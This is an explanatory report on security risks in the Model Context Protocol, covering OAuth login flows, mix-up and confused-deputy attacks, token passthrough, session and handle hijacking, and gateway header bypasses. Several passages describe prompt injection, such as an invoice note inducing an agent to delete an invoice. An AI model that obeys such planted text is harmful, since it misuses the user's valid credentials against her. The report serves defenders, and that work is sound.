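# Security risk classes in tool-calling protocols for AI agents

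## What happens when an AI agent calls an external tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions. The model can only produce text, so to search a database, send an email or change a file, it writes a request to use a tool, which is a function that another program offers. The software around the model then carries out the request. A tool-calling protocol is a shared set of rules for these exchanges that lets a tool written once work with many AI applications. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024. In December 2025, MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. An agent that can access a company's mail and files through such a protocol also gives attackers new ways to access them.

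MCP has spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), by Soria Parra and Delimarsky, two of MCP's lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits (the libraries programmers use to build MCP software) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate the number of people involved because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Actual use also rose steeply, with ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls reaching 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Both figures come from sources with a stake in the protocol, and the Spanish-language news site Diario TI noted in *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* that the download figure has not been independently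 verified.

MCP connects an agent to tools, whereas Agent2Agent, one of the other agent protocols, connects agents to other agents, as Mikelionis explains in *What Is an MCP Server?* MCP is the main protocol to examine for security because so many products already use it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard among AI-driven services and argues that its adoption has grown faster than its security model has developed.

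### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that the user opens, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The server is the program that offers the tools. For each server, the host creates a separate component called a client, which communicates with that server using the protocol.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, assigns most of the security work to the host. The host controls which connections to permit, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the information it needs and should not see into other servers. This keeps the servers' messages separate, but their text is less well separated because the host gives the same model material from every server. The model can then copy something that one server returned into a call to another.

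### One call from start to finish

Suppose an accountant asks an assistant which supplier invoices are overdue, and the company runs an MCP server in front of its invoice database.

The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a description of each tool, consisting of its name, an explanation of what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the parameters it accepts. The host adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads, along with the accountant's question.

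The model then proposes calling the tool `find_invoices` with the status "overdue". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another chapter of the specification, classes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. The host can still stop the call. According to the same chapter, a human should always be able to deny it, and the application should show the user the tool's inputs before sending them. In a specification, "should" is weaker than "must", so an application that lets every call through without asking doesn't break a binding rule.

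If the host allows the call, the client sends it. In the format of revision 2026-07-28, over a network, the request looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_invoices

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
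  "params": {
    "name": "find_invoices",
    "arguments": { "status": "overdue" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "LedgerAssistant", "version": "2.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The upper block contains the HTTP headers, and the lower block contains the message. `POST /mcp` sends the message to the server's single MCP address. The `Accept` line allows the server to answer with either one JSON object (JSON is a common text format for structured data) or a stream of events. `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` repeat the operation and the tool from the message, so a gateway between the client and server can route or block the call without reading the body. A caller could try to evade a block by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous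 one in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) prevents this by requiring the server to reject a request whose headers and body do not match.

In the body, `jsonrpc` names the message format, JSON-RPC 2.0, and the response will carry the same `id` as the request. The model chose `name` and `arguments`. The `_meta` block describes the client. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the protocol version and the client's capabilities on every request, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The sample request in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) omits both from `_meta`, so a developer who copies it will get an error from a server that follows the final text. Empty braces after `clientCapabilities` mean this client supports none of the optional features. `clientInfo` holds the name the client gives itself. Nobody verifies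 it, and the specification warns implementers against basing security decisions on it. To identify its caller, a server needs an access token, a credential that the client presents with each request.

The server now queries the database, usually with its own credentials. It must validate the inputs, enforce access controls and limit the rate of calls. It returns a result containing a list of content items, here the text of the matching invoices, and a flag that marks errors. If the server needs more input, such as a confirmation, it returns a list of what is missing, and the client repeats the call with the answers. The specification calls this a multi round-trip request. The host adds the result to the model's input. The model then either writes its answer to the accountant or proposes another call, and in a long task this cycle can repeat many times before the user sees anything.

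### Local and remote servers

The protocol has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The specification's authorisation rules do not cover stdio, and the server takes its credentials from its environment, for instance from variables set on the machine. Installing a local server means running someone else's program, normally with all the rights of the user who starts it.

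Streamable HTTP is the transport for servers reached over a network. The server runs independently, perhaps in another company's data centre, and can handle many clients at once. Its operator has to identify each caller, and the user's data leaves the user's machine.

A local server can also use HTTP, which can expose it to DNS rebinding. In this attack, someone who controls a website re-points the site's domain name at the visitor's own machine, so that the visitor's browser delivers the attacker's requests to the local server. Revision 2026-07-28 therefore requires servers to check the `Origin` header, in which a browser names the site behind a request. It also recommends that local servers listen only on the machine's loopback address.

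### Who has to trust whom

At each step of the accountant's call, one party depends on another for something it cannot fully check.

| Step | Who relies on whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The server describes its tools | The host and the model on the server | A true account of what each tool does |
| The model proposes a call | The user on the model and the host | A call that serves the request and gives away no private data the tool does not need |
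| The client sends the request | The server on the client | A credential that really belongs to the person behind the call |
| The server acts | The user and the database's owner on the server | Doing what the description promised, and refusing what the caller may not do |
| The result comes back | The host and the model on the server, and on everyone whose text the server passes along | Content that is only data |

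The message format does little to guarantee security. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." A client can follow every syntax rule and still give the model a false tool description, so the developers of the host and server are responsible for enforcing security.

### What an ordinary web interface does differently

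A programmer who connects an online shop to a payment service reads the service's documentation, writes code that makes specific calls in a set order, and tests it. If someone later rewrites the documentation, the shop's code runs as before. The code stores whatever the payment service returns in a variable and treats it as data.

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model chooses which tool to call at run time by reading the tools' descriptions. Anyone who edits a description can therefore change the behaviour of every agent that loads it. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data that tools return as one sequence of text, with no reliable separation between instructions and data. If a supplier types an instruction into the notes field of an invoice, the model receives it when an accountant asks a routine question that retrieves the invoice.

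The amount of server-written text is growing. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers supply tools along with "skills", instructions that teach Claude, Anthropic's model, how to do particular jobs with the service. Diario TI observed that this gives a server's provider influence over how Claude uses the server, and that the announcement gives no detail on who reviews the instructions.

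The NSA lists three features of such systems that established defences handle badly: agents that call new tools at runtime, agents that accept one another's output without checking it, and contexts that leak or blend across tasks. All three follow from the design just described. In a tool call, the client requests and the server responds, so the NSA's further claim that MCP reverses this usual pattern applies only to optional features through which a server asks the client for something. The July 2026 revision lets servers make those requests only in replies within a call that the client began.

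### Revisions, and the end of sessions

The protocol's revisions are named by date. The first, 2024-11-05, came with the launch and was designed for a single desktop application talking to a local process over stdio (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). Revision 2025-03-26 added authorisation and replaced an older network transport with Streamable HTTP. Revision 2025-06-18 added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information or confirmation through the client. Revision 2025-11-25 added experimental support for long-running tasks. The fifth, 2026-07-28, changed how every request works.

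Under protocol version 2025-11-25, a client that wanted to call a tool over HTTP first sent an `initialize` message giving its version and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to each later request. Sessions worked well for one user and one process but badly for large services, because the identifier tied the client to the machine that had issued it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An operator with many machines had to keep sending each client back to the same one or maintain a session store that all of them could read.

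Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that the July revision removed both the opening exchange and the identifier, so the request above carries its version and capabilities itself. The official Model Context Protocol site requires a server to process each request independently and infer nothing from earlier ones, even on the same connection, so any machine can answer any request.

Applications still need to keep state between calls. A server that stores a shopping basket, for example, now returns a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The old session identifier travelled in a header outside the model's context, but the handle is part of the model's text, so a successful attack on the model could leak it. For servers that authenticate callers, the Model Context Protocol chapter on tools advises using the handle only to identify the state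 and checking the caller's rights on every call.

Older software remains in use, and the specification allows clients and servers on earlier revisions to work with newer ones. The NSA's sheet dates from May 2026, so its remarks on stolen sessions apply to revisions up to 2025-11-25 and to servers that still run them.

### Seven classes of risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause harm. For example, the invoice server might paste the `status` argument into a system command without checking it. A threat is a person or event that could cause the harm, such as a supplier who can influence what the model writes in that argument. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same vulnerability poses a much smaller risk on an isolated test machine with invented invoices.

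One workable scheme divides the dangers of MCP into seven classes, several of them named after the safeguard that fails. The scheme is not standard. The NSA, for example, groups its concerns under eight headings, including poor approval workflows and denial of service.

- Authentication covers servers that do not establish who is calling, or that mistake one caller for another.
- Authorisation covers calls that succeed although the caller, or the person behind the caller, has no right to what they obtain.
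- Command execution covers the routes by which a tool call or a server's configuration ends with an attacker's commands running on someone's machine.
- Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction.
- Sampling, a feature that the July 2026 revision deprecated, lets a server ask the client to run a completion on the client's model, and the class covers servers that abuse this access.
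- Logging covers records too thin to reconstruct an attack and records so full that they leak secrets, whether or not they use the protocol's own logging feature, which the same revision deprecated.
- Vulnerability management covers known or discoverable flaws that stay in use because nobody finds them, reports them or installs the fix.

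## How does a tool server know who is calling?

How an MCP server identifies its caller depends on the transport. A local server relies on the operating system, because only someone who can start programs on the machine can start the server. A remote server has to check a credential on every request.

### Local servers and keys in the environment

If the accountant's assistant runs the invoice server on her own laptop, there is no login, because the host starts the server itself. In *Exposed by Design*, a security assessment of MCP servers, Padilla (2026) notes that such a server inherits the user's environment variables and cannot be reached from other machines.

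The server still has to identify itself to the services it calls. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises, for revision 2026-07-28, that the server take its credential from its environment. This credential is usually an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a customer. The user pastes the key into the host's configuration file, and the host passes it to the server as an environment variable.

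Storing a server's key in a file takes a minute to set up, but many such keys never expire, and any program running as the same user can usually open the file. A malicious local server can then read other servers' keys without having to get past a login. A host can reduce this risk by keeping keys in the operating system's credential store and giving each server only its own.

### Logging in to a remote server

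Some remote servers also use static keys, which the client sends with each request. If five colleagues share one key, the server treats them as one caller. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, add that static keys offer no standard way for a user to log in, give consent and link an account across different clients.

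OAuth, a widely used web standard, lets a user authorise a program to act on her account at another service without giving the program her password. MCP uses a version called OAuth 2.1. The MCP server acts as the resource server, which holds what the caller is requesting. An authorisation server, which may belong to the same company or to a separate identity provider, logs the user in and issues access tokens.

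In revision 2026-07-28, the process starts with a refusal. The client sends a request without a token, and the invoice server answers:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://tools.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="invoices:read"
```

The first parameter gives the address of a metadata document. The second gives the scope, which is the set of permissions the request needs.

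1. The client fetches the metadata document, which names the authorisation server. It then fetches that server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens.
2. The client obtains or looks up its client ID, the identifier by which the authorisation server recognises the application.
3. The client generates a random secret, the code verifier, and computes a hash of it, the code challenge. It opens the user's browser at the login address and passes along the client ID, the challenge, the address of the invoice server, and a redirect URI, which is the address to which the browser should return.
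4. The accountant logs in on the authorisation server's page and approves the request.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the redirect URI with an authorisation code. For a desktop application, this address is usually a port on the user's own machine.
6. The client sends the code and the verifier to the token address. The authorisation server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 3, and returns an access token.

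The client then repeats its original request with the token in the `Authorization` header.

The verifier and challenge form a mechanism called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Desktop applications need it because anyone can take apart a copy of the program and find a secret built into it. Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 can't redeem it without the verifier, and the hash does not reveal the verifier. PKCE therefore proves that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the login, but not which program that is.

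The access token has a similar limit, because it is a bearer token and the server accepts it from whoever presents it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* warns that requests with a stolen token look legitimate, whether the thief took it from the client's storage or from a server's cache or logs. In May 2026 the NSA criticised MCP for leaving token expiry and rotation to implementers. The rules for revision 2026-07-28 recommend short-lived access tokens. For clients that cannot keep a secret, they also require authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without another login. The tool server must also check that a token was meant for it, though this rule matters mostly for authorisation.

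### Registering clients that nobody has met

Step 2 requires the authorisation server to have a record of the application, including a name to show on the consent page and a list of redirect URIs to which it may send codes. Inside one company, an administrator can enter these by hand, and the specification still ranks such pre-registration first. But it doesn't scale when any user may connect any assistant to any server.

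Revision 2025-03-26 therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client posts its name and redirect URIs to a public address and receives a client ID at once. An attacker can register the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 remote servers that used OAuth and found that 114 accepted any redirect URI from an anonymous applicant.

An attacker exploits this by registering a client whose redirect URI points to a website the attacker controls, then persuading a victim to open a login link with that client's ID. The victim sees the service's genuine login page. After the victim approves, the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and holds the verifier. The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers, the public identifiers for individual vulnerabilities, seven of them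 for this flaw.

All 119 servers tested had at least one authentication flaw, but they are not representative of all servers that use OAuth. The team started with 2,428 servers and tested only those with dynamic registration, since the others needed manual work for each server. It also had to exclude 316 servers behind strict enterprise access controls, which were probably among the better protected.

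In July 2025 Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed a replacement. The client's ID becomes a web address, and the application's developer publishes a short document there:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://ledger.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "LedgerAssistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
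}
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorisation server fetches the document, confirms that the `client_id` inside exactly matches the document's address, and rejects any redirect URI the document does not list. An attacker can publish another document under the name LedgerAssistant, but only at a different address, and cannot add a redirect URI to the genuine one. Identity now depends on control of a web domain. Revision 2025-11-25 made these documents the preferred method for parties with no prior relationship. Revision 2026-07-28 deprecated dynamic registration, though it still works with authorisation servers that don't support the newer method.

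LedgerAssistant's redirect URI points to the user's own machine, so a malicious program on that machine can impersonate LedgerAssistant by listening on the same port and presenting its public client ID. According to the specification, the documents cannot prevent this by themselves. The specification requires the consent page to show the hostname of the redirect URI and recommends an extra warning for local addresses. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 72 of the 119 servers did not display the redirect URI. Fetching an address that a stranger supplies also exposes the authorisation server to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a program send requests to places the attacker cannot reach.

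### The mix-up attack

An assistant that connects to many MCP servers deals with many authorisation servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send them a code that an honest authorisation server issued. Suppose an attacker runs a free currency converter, and the accountant adds it to the assistant she also uses for invoices.

1. The converter refuses the first request and names the attacker's authorisation server. The client records that this login belongs to the attacker's server and opens the browser there.
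2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the company's genuine authorisation server. It copies the assistant's client ID, redirect URI and code challenge, but names the invoice server as the target.
3. The accountant sees her company's real login page with her own assistant's name on it, and approves.
4. The company's authorisation server sends a code to the assistant at the correct redirect URI.
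5. The client's record for this login points to the attacker's server, so the client sends the code and the verifier there.
6. The attacker redeems both at the company's authorisation server and receives a token for the invoice server.

PKCE fails here because the client itself hands over the verifier. Checking the redirect URI does not help either, since the URI is genuine. Client metadata documents make step 2 easier because the client has the same public ID at every authorisation server.

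The remedy comes from RFC 9207, an internet standards document. In step 4, the authorisation server adds a parameter called `iss`, for issuer, which contains its own identifier. The client has recorded the attacker's identifier, finds the company's in the response, and must discard the response before sending the code anywhere. Revision 2026-07-28 specifies what the client does in each case:

| The metadata promises `iss` | The response contains `iss` | What the client does |
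|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceeds |

The metadata in this attack comes from the attacker, who can leave out the promise to send `iss`. The client still catches the mismatch if the company's server sends `iss`, but otherwise the client proceeds and the attack succeeds. The July 2026 revision only recommends that authorisation servers send the parameter, though according to Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to require it. The client must also compare `iss` with the recorded issuer exactly, without normalising trailing slashes or capital letters, and the recorded issuer must come from metadata that the client has validated.

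A second rule protects the client's credentials. Some clients receive a secret when they register and present it when they redeem a code. If an attacker takes over the invoice server and changes its metadata to name the attacker's authorisation server, a client that stored the secret under the invoice server's name would send it to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol change log for the July revision requires clients to store credentials under the issuer, never to use them with another authorisation server, and to register again when the authorisation server changes. Metadata documents are exempt because their addresses are public and meant to work with any authorisation server.

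### How many servers answer anyone?

Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) describe their method most fully. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and collected 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. A manual check of 100 servers found one false positive. Search engines miss servers behind firewalls, so the figures cover only servers that outsiders can find.

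Later figures are higher but don't measure the same thing. In July 2026 Padilla tested 414 servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. This share includes servers with static keys, and the comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is about 70%. Some of the remaining difference may come from selection, because servers that accept unknown callers are easier to test. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

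The newest figure is from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which reported on 2 December that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. The source is a personal engineering blog that uses telemetry from AllMCPs, a directory of servers, so the rise from 40.55% is weak evidence that more servers now lack authentication.

Several security companies have also published counts, and all of them sell products that address the problem. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase is probably services that were already online. Goldberg's earlier scan for the company Knostic, described in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 exposed servers. The team checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without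 a login. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* then reported that all 1,862 required no authentication, which the team had not verified.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* is more useful for judging the danger because it separates listing tools from using them. Of the exposed servers that this cloud security company examined, about 70% gave an anonymous caller the full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Typically, the operator had stored the database's credentials in the MCP server, which used them for every caller, so an intruder's query reached the database under the same credentials as any other.

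Wiz blames old software. It reports that nearly all these servers still negotiate revision 2024-11-05, which predates authorisation in MCP. Censys found 89.4% on 2025-03-26. These results may reflect the version each scanner proposed more than the age of the servers' software, because in these revisions a server normally replies with the client's proposed version if it supports it.

### Should the protocol require authentication?

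Authorisation is optional in revision 2026-07-28, as it was in the June 2025 text (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server that uses HTTP and supports authorisation "should" follow the OAuth rules.

Critics argue that making authentication optional has spread insecure servers. Techzine argues that security mechanisms arrived only after companies had built MCP into production systems. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely. Censys describes an exposed server without authentication as, in effect, an interface that lets anyone run its functions. On the critics' view, developers copy the simplest working example, and most will skip an optional safeguard. Padilla supports this view by reporting that popular cloud platforms give a new server a public address without requiring a login.

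There is also a good case for keeping authentication optional. A local server does not need a browser login, and a server that publishes weather forecasts or product documentation has nothing to protect. Wiz, a security vendor, accepts that many servers allow anonymous access by design and that this is not automatically a risk. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. It exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

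The measurements support basing authentication requirements on what a server can reach. A universal requirement would burden the harmless majority of servers and would not protect those whose operators never update them. Wiz recommends that a public server require authentication before it runs a tool, even if anyone may read the list of tools. Where that isn't possible, the operator should limit the server's own credentials so that an anonymous caller can't reach anything sensitive. Hosting platforms and software libraries could do more than the specification by making a login the default for new servers.

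### What a valid login leaves open

Authentication establishes whose token a server received, but a caller with a valid token can still cause harm. *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, by the security vendor Akamai, describes the MCP server for the Apache Doris database, which verifies each user's token, assigns the user a clearance level from "Public" to "Secret", and checks queries before running them. Akamai still found an SQL injection flaw in the server, unrelated to the login check, that could let a caller's text become part of a database command.

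More often, the server checks too little after login. The NSA reports that implementations with authentication often do not distinguish between users who may read records and users who may delete them. Zhou and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation from one tool call to the next, regardless of who is calling.

Even careful permission checks can pass a call the user didn't ask for. For example, an accountant may have permission to delete invoices, and a supplier's note in an invoice may induce the model to delete one. The request arrives with her valid token and looks the same to the server as a deletion she asked for.

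## What may the caller do, and on whose behalf?

Suppose the invoice server has verified the accountant's identity from her token, and she asks her assistant to delete a duplicate invoice. The server must settle three more questions before deleting the invoice.

- Whose rights apply? The server can act with the accountant's rights or with its own, which are often much wider.
- Which service is the token for? Her company's authorisation server may issue tokens for a dozen services, and a token for the calendar should not open the invoices.
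- Which action may she take on which object? She may have the right to read every invoice but delete only those of her own department.

Answering one of these questions correctly does not settle the others. A server can confirm that a token was meant for it and then use an administrator's database account to delete an invoice without checking whose it is.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate privileges for a person who is not entitled to them. In MCP, the usual example is a proxy server, an MCP server that passes requests to another company's service. Suppose the accountant's firm keeps its receipts with an outside storage service, and AI assistants reach them through an MCP proxy. The storage service has its own authorisation server, which identifies the proxy as a single application, whichever assistant is using it.

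The security guidance that Model Context Protocol publishes for revision 2026-07-28 gives four conditions, all of which the attack needs:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the storage service.
- The proxy lets clients register themselves dynamically, and each gets its own client ID.
- After the first approval, the storage service's authorisation server leaves a cookie in the user's browser that records her consent.
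- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each client before it sends her on to the storage service.

The attack then takes eight steps.

1. The accountant logs in through the proxy in the normal way.
2. The storage service's authorisation server sets the consent cookie for the proxy's client ID.
3. Later, the attacker registers a new client at the proxy with a redirect URI on the attacker's own site, and sends the accountant a link that starts a login for it.
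4. She clicks the link, and her browser still holds the cookie.
5. The storage service's authorisation server finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
6. The proxy issues an authorisation code for the new client, and her browser delivers it to the attacker's redirect URI.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token for the proxy.
8. The attacker can now use the storage service as the accountant.

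The diagrams in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which covers revision 2025-11-25, show that just before step 6 the storage service sends its own code to the proxy, which redeems it and then issues a second code that goes to the attacker. The storage service has done nothing wrong, since it sent its code to the correct address and the accountant did consent to the proxy. She never consented to the attacker's client, and only the proxy could have asked her for that consent.

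Per-client consent interrupts the attack between steps 4 and 5. The proxy keeps a list of the client IDs each user has approved and checks it before redirecting the user. The attacker's client isn't on the accountant's list, so the proxy shows her a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect URI, and she can refuse.

An attacker may try to get around the consent page by starting a login at the proxy, approving it in their own browser, and sending the accountant the link that leads straight to the storage service. To prevent this, the proxy stores a random value, the OAuth `state` parameter, in the user's browser only after the user approves. The accountant's browser doesn't have this value, so the proxy rejects the request when it comes back, and step 6 fails. If the proxy stores the value before approval, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

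The attack still works against proxies that support the deprecated dynamic registration. The chapter on Model Context Protocol's authorisation security applies its consent rule only to dynamically registered clients, which looks too narrow. A stranger can introduce a client just as easily by publishing a metadata document, so a proxy that accepts any such document needs the same consent page.

### One token, two services

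The company's authorisation server issues tokens for both the calendar server and the invoice server. Decoded, the accountant's calendar token might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "accountant-17",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "scope": "records:read",
  "exp": 1791380000
}
```

`iss` identifies the issuer, `sub` the user and `exp` the expiry time. `aud` identifies the audience, which is the service the authorisation server issued the token for and the only one that should accept it.

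Suppose an attacker has taken over the calendar server, which receives this token with every request, and sends a copy to the invoice server. The signature is genuine, the invoice server trusts the issuer, the token has not expired, and both services use a scope called `records:read`. If the invoice server checks only these things, it returns the accountant's invoices. If it also checks that `aud` matches its own address, it finds the calendar server's address instead and returns a 401 error. Without this check, an attacker who takes over the least secure service could use the tokens it receives to get into the others.

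The client requests the audience that the token will name. Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the tool server's address in a `resource` parameter, both when it opens the login page and when it exchanges the authorisation code for a token. The client must send the parameter even if the authorisation server ignores it, in which case the token may be valid for several services. The tool server must then verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient, or reject the token.

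### Passing the token on

Many MCP servers are thin layers over an existing interface. If the invoice server gets its data from an outside accounting service, the easiest design is to forward the token it received from the client to that service. The MCP specification calls this token passthrough and has forbidden it since at least revision 2025-11-25.

Forwarding a client's token works only if the accounting service accepts tokens issued for another service, which audience checks are meant to prevent. The client can then use the same token to call the accounting service directly, skipping any rate limits and input checks the MCP server applies. Forwarding also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the accounting service's logs may show the wrong source for the requests, and an MCP server that cannot read the token cannot tell its clients apart.

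Developers have a legitimate reason to forward the user's token. The accounting service receives the accountant's own token and applies her permissions, whereas a server that uses one shared credential gives every caller the same access. The permitted design keeps this advantage. The MCP server acts as an OAuth client of the accounting service and obtains a second token for it from that service's authorisation server. If the accountant logs in there herself, the second token carries her permissions. This design requires an extra login, and the MCP server has to store users' tokens, which the operator must then protect.

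### Stolen sessions and stolen handles

When the protocol still had session identifiers, some servers checked the user's credential only once, at the start of the session, and then accepted the identifier as proof of identity. Anyone who obtained the identifier could make calls as that user.

The second attack from that period needed several machines that shared a message queue. The attacker sent one machine an event with the victim's session identifier, and the machine queued the event under that identifier. Another machine, which was serving the victim, collected the event and delivered it to the victim's client as if it were an ordinary response. The attacker only had to plant text where the victim's model would read it, and did not need to read anything.

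The Model Context Protocol prohibited using sessions for authentication and recommended storing session data under a key of the form `<user_id>:<session_id>`. But in May 2026 the NSA complained that implementers could still choose whether to link a session to an identity.

A server that supports only revision 2026-07-28 should ignore a session identifier from an older client. In *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis for Akamai that preceded the release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri list protocol-level session hijacking among the risks that removing sessions eliminates. They add that developers now have to build the replacement themselves, and it can be hijacked in the same way. For example, a server that finds a shopping basket by its state handle alone will give the basket to anyone who presents the handle.

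The remedy has the same form as before. Suppose the server creates handle `b7f3` for the accountant and stores her basket under `accountant-17:b7f3`. A colleague, `buyer-04`, obtains the handle and calls the tool with it. The server takes the user ID from the colleague's verified token, looks up `buyer-04:b7f3` and finds nothing. This works only because the user ID comes from the token. If the client could supply it as an argument, the colleague could enter `accountant-17` and get the accountant's basket.

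Keying by user has two limits. A server without a login has no verified user to put in the key, so its handle works like a password and should be random and short-lived. If an injected instruction makes the accountant's own assistant misuse the handle, the call arrives with her token and the lookup succeeds.

In a multi round-trip request, the July revision also lets the server attach a block of state that the client returns with its answers. An attacker can alter this block on the way. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the specification warns developers to verify the block's integrity but prescribes no method. They raise the same concern about the unsigned `_meta` block, where a client can claim to belong to the administrator's organisation. Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but this argument follows from the message format and does not depend on the company's data.

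### When the gateway checks one thing and the server does another

Suppose a company's gateway reads the `Mcp-Name` header and stops every call to `delete_invoice`. If a caller writes `find_invoices` in the header and `delete_invoice` in the message body, the call passes the gateway, and the server has to catch the mismatch. Under revision 2026-07-28 it returns HTTP status 400 with this error:

```json
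{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name header value 'find_invoices' does not match body value 'delete_invoice'"
  }
}
```

Servers can also have individual tool arguments copied into headers, such as a region or a tenant ID, which identifies one customer organisation on a shared service. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, the proposal behind these headers, describes how a caller could use a false value to have a request sent to a less secure region, or to escape a rate limit by naming another tenant.

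The server makes the comparison, so a gateway depends on the server behind it for this check. Servers on earlier revisions do not recognize these headers and compare nothing. Model Context Protocol therefore advises gateways to reject requests whose protocol version does not require the check. Because the client also writes the version header, an operator should confirm that the server behind the gateway performs the comparison.

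Encoding can also let a forbidden tool call past a gateway. Clients send tool names with unusual characters in the header as Base64, which writes any data as plain text, and the server decodes the name before comparing it with the body. A gateway that searches the raw header for `delete_invoice` would miss the encoded form, while the server would find that the header and body match. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them. A list of permitted tools is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then rejects any name it doesn't recognise.

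A matching header and body show only that the caller wrote the same value in both. If the accountant's model puts another company's tenant ID in both places, the request passes this check. *HTTP Standardization* therefore requires the server to verify a tenant ID against the authenticated user's permissions before granting access.

### Scopes that are too wide

A scope such as `invoices:read` limits what a token can do if someone steals it or a model misuses it. How much protection this gives depends on how the client chooses which scopes to request. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client requests the scopes that the server names when it first refuses a request. If the server names none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. A server that publishes all its scopes and names none in the refusal will therefore receive tokens that carry every scope it offers.

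This fallback is deliberate, because a general-purpose assistant cannot know which of an unfamiliar service's permissions it will need. The authorisation server and the user decide instead. But the same guidance warns that users abandon consent pages with long lists of permissions, and those who stay have little basis for rejecting individual ones.

The alternative is to start small and ask for more. The accountant's client first obtains a token for reading. When she asks for a deletion, the server answers:

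```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="invoices:delete",
  resource_metadata="https://tools.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

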